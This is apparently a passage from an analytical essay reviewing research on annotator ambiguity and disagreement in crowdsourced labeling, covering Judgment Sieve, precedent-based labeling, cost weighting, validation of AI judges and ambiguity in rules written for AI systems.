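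But it can't rule out a moderate drop, because with five items a real drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The mismatched remedies may also have raised scores and hidden a drop. Guidelines raised ambiguity on the most disputed word pairs and could have done the same on the most ambiguous ones. Context may likewise have raised disagreement. A proper control would have new workers rate the same items under the baseline instructions. Chen and Zhang could also have used some of the baseline ranges to choose the items and the rest to calculate the items' starting scores, although each item had only five ranges to split.

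Regression to the mean can't explain why average ambiguity fell when all 50 items got context, because nobody selected those items for their scores. Different people rated the items in each condition, so some of the fall could still come from differences between the raters, but this result is the paper's best evidence that context reduces ambiguity.

The results for guidelines are less encouraging across all 50 items. Disagreement fell on the five most disputed items, but the average over all 50 rose slightly, so disagreement must have risen on average among the other 45. You would expect this pattern if the guidelines did nothing and the scores moved toward the average, or if the guidelines helped with the disputed items but confused people about the others. The second explanation is closer to what Chen and Zhang propose, but the two can't be told apart from their data.

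### Does targeting beat treating everything?

Chen and Zhang's main hypothesis about efficiency was that choosing a remedy for each item based on its baseline scores would reduce uncertainty more efficiently than giving every item the same remedy. The experiments did not confirm this.

"Judgment Sieve" tested the selection rule in a simulation using ratings already collected. Each selected item took its ratings from the context or guideline condition, whichever the rule chose, and every other item kept its baseline ratings. Average ambiguity and average disagreement were both lower than the baseline in both tasks, but none of the falls was significant. The largest were 8.7%, for disagreement about word pairs, and 6.4%, for the ambiguity of comments.

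Chen and Zhang point out that the rule changes at most ten of the 50 items, so even a useful remedy would barely move the average. That is a fair explanation for the lack of significance, but it also means the simulation had little chance of confirming the hypothesis. Other cutoffs didn't give a clearer result. For word pairs, targeting lowered disagreement but hardly changed ambiguity, perhaps because the guidelines added about as much ambiguity as context removed. For comments, targeting lowered ambiguity, while disagreement stayed about the same or rose.

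The simulation also favors targeting because only the selected items get new ratings. In the earlier example, the top 10% of items would fall from 0.50 to 0.44 without any remedy. If new people rated every item, the others would rise slightly and the average would stay at 0.30. In the simulation, the others keep their old scores, so the average falls to 0.294. Selection alone therefore produces a 2% improvement, which does not occur under a policy of treating every item.

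The simulation also differs from the actual procedure in that it applies the guidelines only to the items selected for them. In Judgment Sieve, everyone who rates any item in the next round would read them. The condition in which all 50 items got the guidelines is therefore a closer match for those later ratings, and average disagreement did not fall in that condition. A fairer comparison would collect new ratings for every item under each policy, including a policy of doing nothing, and apply any guidelines a policy produces to all the items.

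## Using the distinction to collect labels for AI systems

Suppose you are paying people to label comments to train or test a model that detects toxicity. In the first round, annotators were uncertain about some items. You can add the information an item lacks, clarify the rule that annotators apply, or keep the spread of answers as part of the data.

The first two responses come from Judgment Sieve. The third is often available too, because people building a dataset, unlike moderators, don't need a verdict on every comment.

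| What you find | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most annotators mark wide ranges | The item lacks information | Complete the item |
| Ranges are still wide after you add context | The item really is borderline | Keep the spread |
| Ranges are narrow but far apart, and annotators read the instructions differently | The rule has a gap | Clarify the rule |
| Ranges are narrow but far apart, and annotators read the instructions the same way | People have different values or experiences | Keep the spread |

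Ranges alone can't separate the last two rows. For that you need annotators' reasons, or some information about who they are.

Chen also describes tasks where measuring both kinds of uncertainty may not be worth the effort. If you ask people what they prefer, their disagreement may be what you want to know. If the task is purely perceptual, such as judging a faint sound, there may be no context to add.

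An ambiguous item can be completed in several ways, one for each reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) discusses a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. The paper proposes detecting such ambiguities and writing a separate version of the item for each reading. The same approach would turn "bank, money" into two items, one for each kind of bank, and avoid the confusion that a randomly chosen example sentence caused.

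### Recording the cause during labeling

Chen argues that you have to record people's uncertainty when they make their judgments, because single ratings don't preserve its cause. Annotators who can't express doubt may pick an answer at random or guess what the majority will say.

If five annotators have no idea whether a comment is toxic and each picks at random, they split three to two, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. Five confident annotators who disagree can produce the same split. If the unsure annotators instead all vote "not toxic" because they guess that most people will, the comment looks clear, and no later analysis of those votes can show that they were unsure.

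You could still pay people to mark ranges later, but Chen points out that this extra work may cancel out what you saved by collecting simple labels. Recording whether uncertainty came from ambiguity or disagreement also helps if problems appear later. High disagreement is a reason to look at which annotators you recruited, and high ambiguity is a reason to look at which items you chose.

Chen proposes using ranges to test models as well. In the dissertation's example, people mark ranges for how spam-like some emails are, and a model gives its own ranges for the same emails. If people's ranges for an email are 0.4 wide on average and the model's is 0.1, the model is probably overconfident. Chen didn't test this proposal.

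Comparing the widths of the ranges would miss some overconfidence. Suppose half the annotators confidently place an email near 0.2 and the other half confidently place it near 0.8. All their ranges are narrow, so a model that confidently answers 0.2 passes the check, even though half the annotators reject its answer. If the model is meant to predict how people will judge an email, its uncertainty should reflect disagreement between people as well as each person's doubt.

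### What each response costs

The pay in Chen and Zhang's experiments gives a rough idea of the costs. Workers earned $5 for rating ten word pairs or $7 for rating ten comments. With 25 workers, one round of labels on 50 items cost $125 for word pairs and $175 for comments. Deliberation required another 20 workers per task at $20 each, which added $400 per task. These figures leave out bonuses, platform fees and the facilitator's time.

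You then have to pay for labels that use the new guidelines. A first round, deliberation and a second round on all 50 items would cost $650 for word pairs or $750 for comments. Deliberation accounts for $400 of either total, which could instead buy 16 more ranges for every word pair or 11 for every comment. The extra ranges would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

Targeting specific items saves the most money when you add context. Collecting new ranges for the five most ambiguous items would cost $12.50 or $17.50, plus the cost of finding the context. Discussing only the five most disputed items might cut the cost of discussion from $400 to about $40, if it fell in proportion to the number of items. But the resulting guideline changes the instructions for every item, so you may still need to relabel all of them.

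The cost of deliberation matters less for a large dataset. At the same rates, labeling 10,000 comments once would cost $35,000, so $400 would be a small price for a good rule. However, the guidelines in the experiments didn't lower average disagreement.

Chen and Zhang have published the code for their prototype. They suggest using the procedure for moderation and grading, but they tested it only with paid crowd workers.

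### When people disagree about values

The most serious objection to Judgment Sieve is that its disagreement score doesn't distinguish an unclear rule from a real difference in values. Jayaweera and Dorr trace disagreement to ambiguous text, unclear guidelines, or annotators' own knowledge and habits, and they say that no established method separates ambiguous text from the other two causes. Ranges help identify doubt about the item, but Judgment Sieve sends disagreement from the other two causes to deliberation without distinguishing between them.

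*Case Law Grounding*, a later paper by Chen and Zhang, draws on earlier research which found that people who had been targets of toxic content tended to give higher toxicity ratings, while people who had often seen such content tended to give lower ones. Suppose three workers who have never been targets discuss a taunt, decide it is harmless, and write a guideline saying so. Later annotators who have been targets are then supposed to follow it. The disagreement score falls, which looks like success, but nobody has persuaded these annotators, and the labels no longer reflect their view.

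The procedure does not require the two or three people in a discussion to represent the people the labels will affect. Chen suggests that experts could lead the discussions, or that graders could leave disputes to their instructor. Either might produce clearer rules, but one group can still impose its values on another through a clear rule. An easy safeguard is to keep the first-round labels after a guideline replaces them, and to let later annotators say when they think the guideline gives the wrong answer.

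Chen and Zhang recognize that some disagreement is legitimate, but they argue that people who have to make a decision often need to reduce uncertainty anyway. This is a good argument for moderation, where a post either stays up or comes down. It is less convincing for datasets, and even a moderator can decide and still record who disagreed.

One use for a preserved split is to decide how much each of a model's mistakes should count. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, give each item a cost based on its votes:

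cost = |log((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

A unanimous vote among five people gives an item a weight of 1.79, and a three-to-two vote gives it 0.29, so a mistake on the unanimous item counts about six times as much. The total weight of the model's mistakes is then divided by the total weight of all the items. On a large set of online comments, one toxicity model got 5.3% of the labels wrong, but its mistakes made up only 1.8% of the total weight. Most of them were on comments that had divided the annotators.

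That is useful, but the votes don't show why people were divided. If two of the five annotators have been targets of abuse and confidently call a comment toxic, the formula treats the comment as a borderline case where a mistake hardly matters. The votes preserve the minority's view, but the formula gives it little weight.

The benefits for training are less certain. Kang and Mussmann tried giving costly items more weight, sampling them more often, training only on the clearest items, and predicting the size of the vote margin, with inconsistent results. But Jayaweera and Dorr cite earlier work in which models that learned from the full spread of answers matched human judgments better and predicted single labels more accurately. Keeping the spread takes little effort once you have collected it, so there is a good case for doing so even if you later train on majority labels.

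### Using past decisions instead of more rules

Clarifying the guidelines becomes harder as their number grows. Deliberation added five or six guidelines per task in the experiments, so ten similar rounds would add more than 50. Chen and Zhang warn that annotators eventually struggle to understand the guidelines or find the right one.

*Case Law Grounding*, which Chen and Zhang presented in August 2025, uses precedents instead of a rulebook, much like Chen's method for yes-or-no labels. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one, a person or a language model picks those that apply, and the decisions in those cases determine the new decision.

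With this method, nobody has to put the underlying rule into words. Chen and Zhang compared it with written guidelines on two tasks. In one, people from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and the correct answer was what the community's moderators had done. In the other, people who often saw toxic posts rated toxicity from one to five. Chen and Zhang grouped them by whether they had been targets of such posts, and the correct answer was the average rating from earlier annotators with the same experience.

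| Group | Gain for people (percentage points) | Gain for the language model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but some rest on very few cases. The people from r/Coronavirus judged one batch of ten comments, and those from r/Games judged two batches. The language model was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, and the similarity search used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Both are now old, and newer models may be better at applying written guidelines, which would reduce the advantage of precedents. The last column is therefore best read as a record of how these older models performed.

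Participants also gave their own verdict after reading the past cases, without having to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups with significant gains, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. So it seems to matter that precedents are binding, and showing annotators similar examples may not be enough. But for r/AmItheAsshole, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the forum's moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments.

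The objection about values is partly met because each group can have its own precedents. But "accurate" here means matching what the group decided before, so the method also repeats old mistakes and outdated norms. Chen suggests letting precedents expire and allowing later annotators to overturn them. Because every decision lists the precedents behind it, software could find decisions that relied on an overturned case. Tracing the effects of a bad guideline in the instructions would be much harder.

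### Choosing an AI judge

Many developers now use one language model to judge the output of another, and they choose the judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what happens when an item has several acceptable ratings, because the item or the criteria are ambiguous, or because people disagree on principle.

Suppose annotators consider both 3 and 4 acceptable ratings for an answer, but the form allows only one and most of them enter 3. A judge that gives 4 looks wrong, although the annotators would have accepted that rating. If this happens often, you may choose a judge because it breaks ties the way people do. In the paper's experiments, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

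Range annotation avoids the problem in this example because annotators mark every rating they accept. It can also show whether each person accepts several ratings or different people accept different ones. In the first case, you can accept any rating in the shared range. In the second, you first have to decide whose standard the judge should follow.

### Asking experts about the items that divide models

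Models can also help find gaps in the rules. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education experts who were labeling what tutors do in math lessons. Their codebook, the written guide to the labels, had 29 categories. The researchers had six language models apply an early version to 6,595 remarks by tutors and picked out remarks the models disagreed on. They then tried several ways of using the experts' time to improve the codebook, and a language model wrote each revision. To test the revisions, they had the six models label 4,032 other remarks and compared the models' answers with labels the experts had agreed on.

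| Codebook | Hours per expert for the revision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Language model revises it alone | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 0.9 | 53.7% at best |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 3.0 | 60.5% at best |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | – | 57.8% |

Without the experts' input, the language model could identify where the labels were unclear but had no information about how the experts would settle them. Each expert labeled and explained 60 disputed remarks to provide that information. Disagreement between models, like a vote count, shows where there is a problem but not what caused it. Here, the experts' explanations identified the cause.

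The same two experts had spent six months labeling lessons and arguing about the categories, and they drew on that experience when they wrote their explanations. They also tried this method last, after practicing with the other two, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace those six months. Their final codebook may also have been at a disadvantage, because they had settled many of the test labels under earlier versions of the rules and hadn't revisited them.

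### Rules written for AI systems

Developers also write rules for language models to follow, and these rules can be as unclear as instructions for annotators. Dong and colleagues describe two studies of this problem. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for AI* (2026), Luxi He and colleagues had a panel of language models judge whether behavior complied with a rule, and treated a wider spread of verdicts as a sign that the rule was more ambiguous. They tried to narrow the spread by repeatedly rewriting the rule, or by telling the models how to interpret it, with instructions similar to the conventions courts use for reading statutes.

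In the other study, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford and colleagues tried to work out the principles behind preference labels, which record which of several responses somebody preferred. But when different systems applied the same list of principles, they agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that you can't evaluate principles separately from whoever interprets them. The same caution applies to a guideline from deliberation, because the annotators who use it may understand it differently from the people who wrote it.

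You can test a draft rule before paying for labels. Dong and colleagues had language models invent cases and play people with different viewpoints, then measured how much their verdicts conflicted. For 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' ranking correlated at 0.48 with a ranking from real people, which cost about $1,800 to collect. That is good enough to flag some unclear rules but not to replace human raters. Simulating raters worked better than asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

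Results from Dong and colleagues give little reason to think that leaving a disputed guideline vague will make it acceptable to people with different values. In four online consultations, vaguer proposals did not reliably win more support across opposing groups. In a separate experiment on political discussion, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while opposition changed little. These results are only correlations, and the vagueness scores came from simulated raters.
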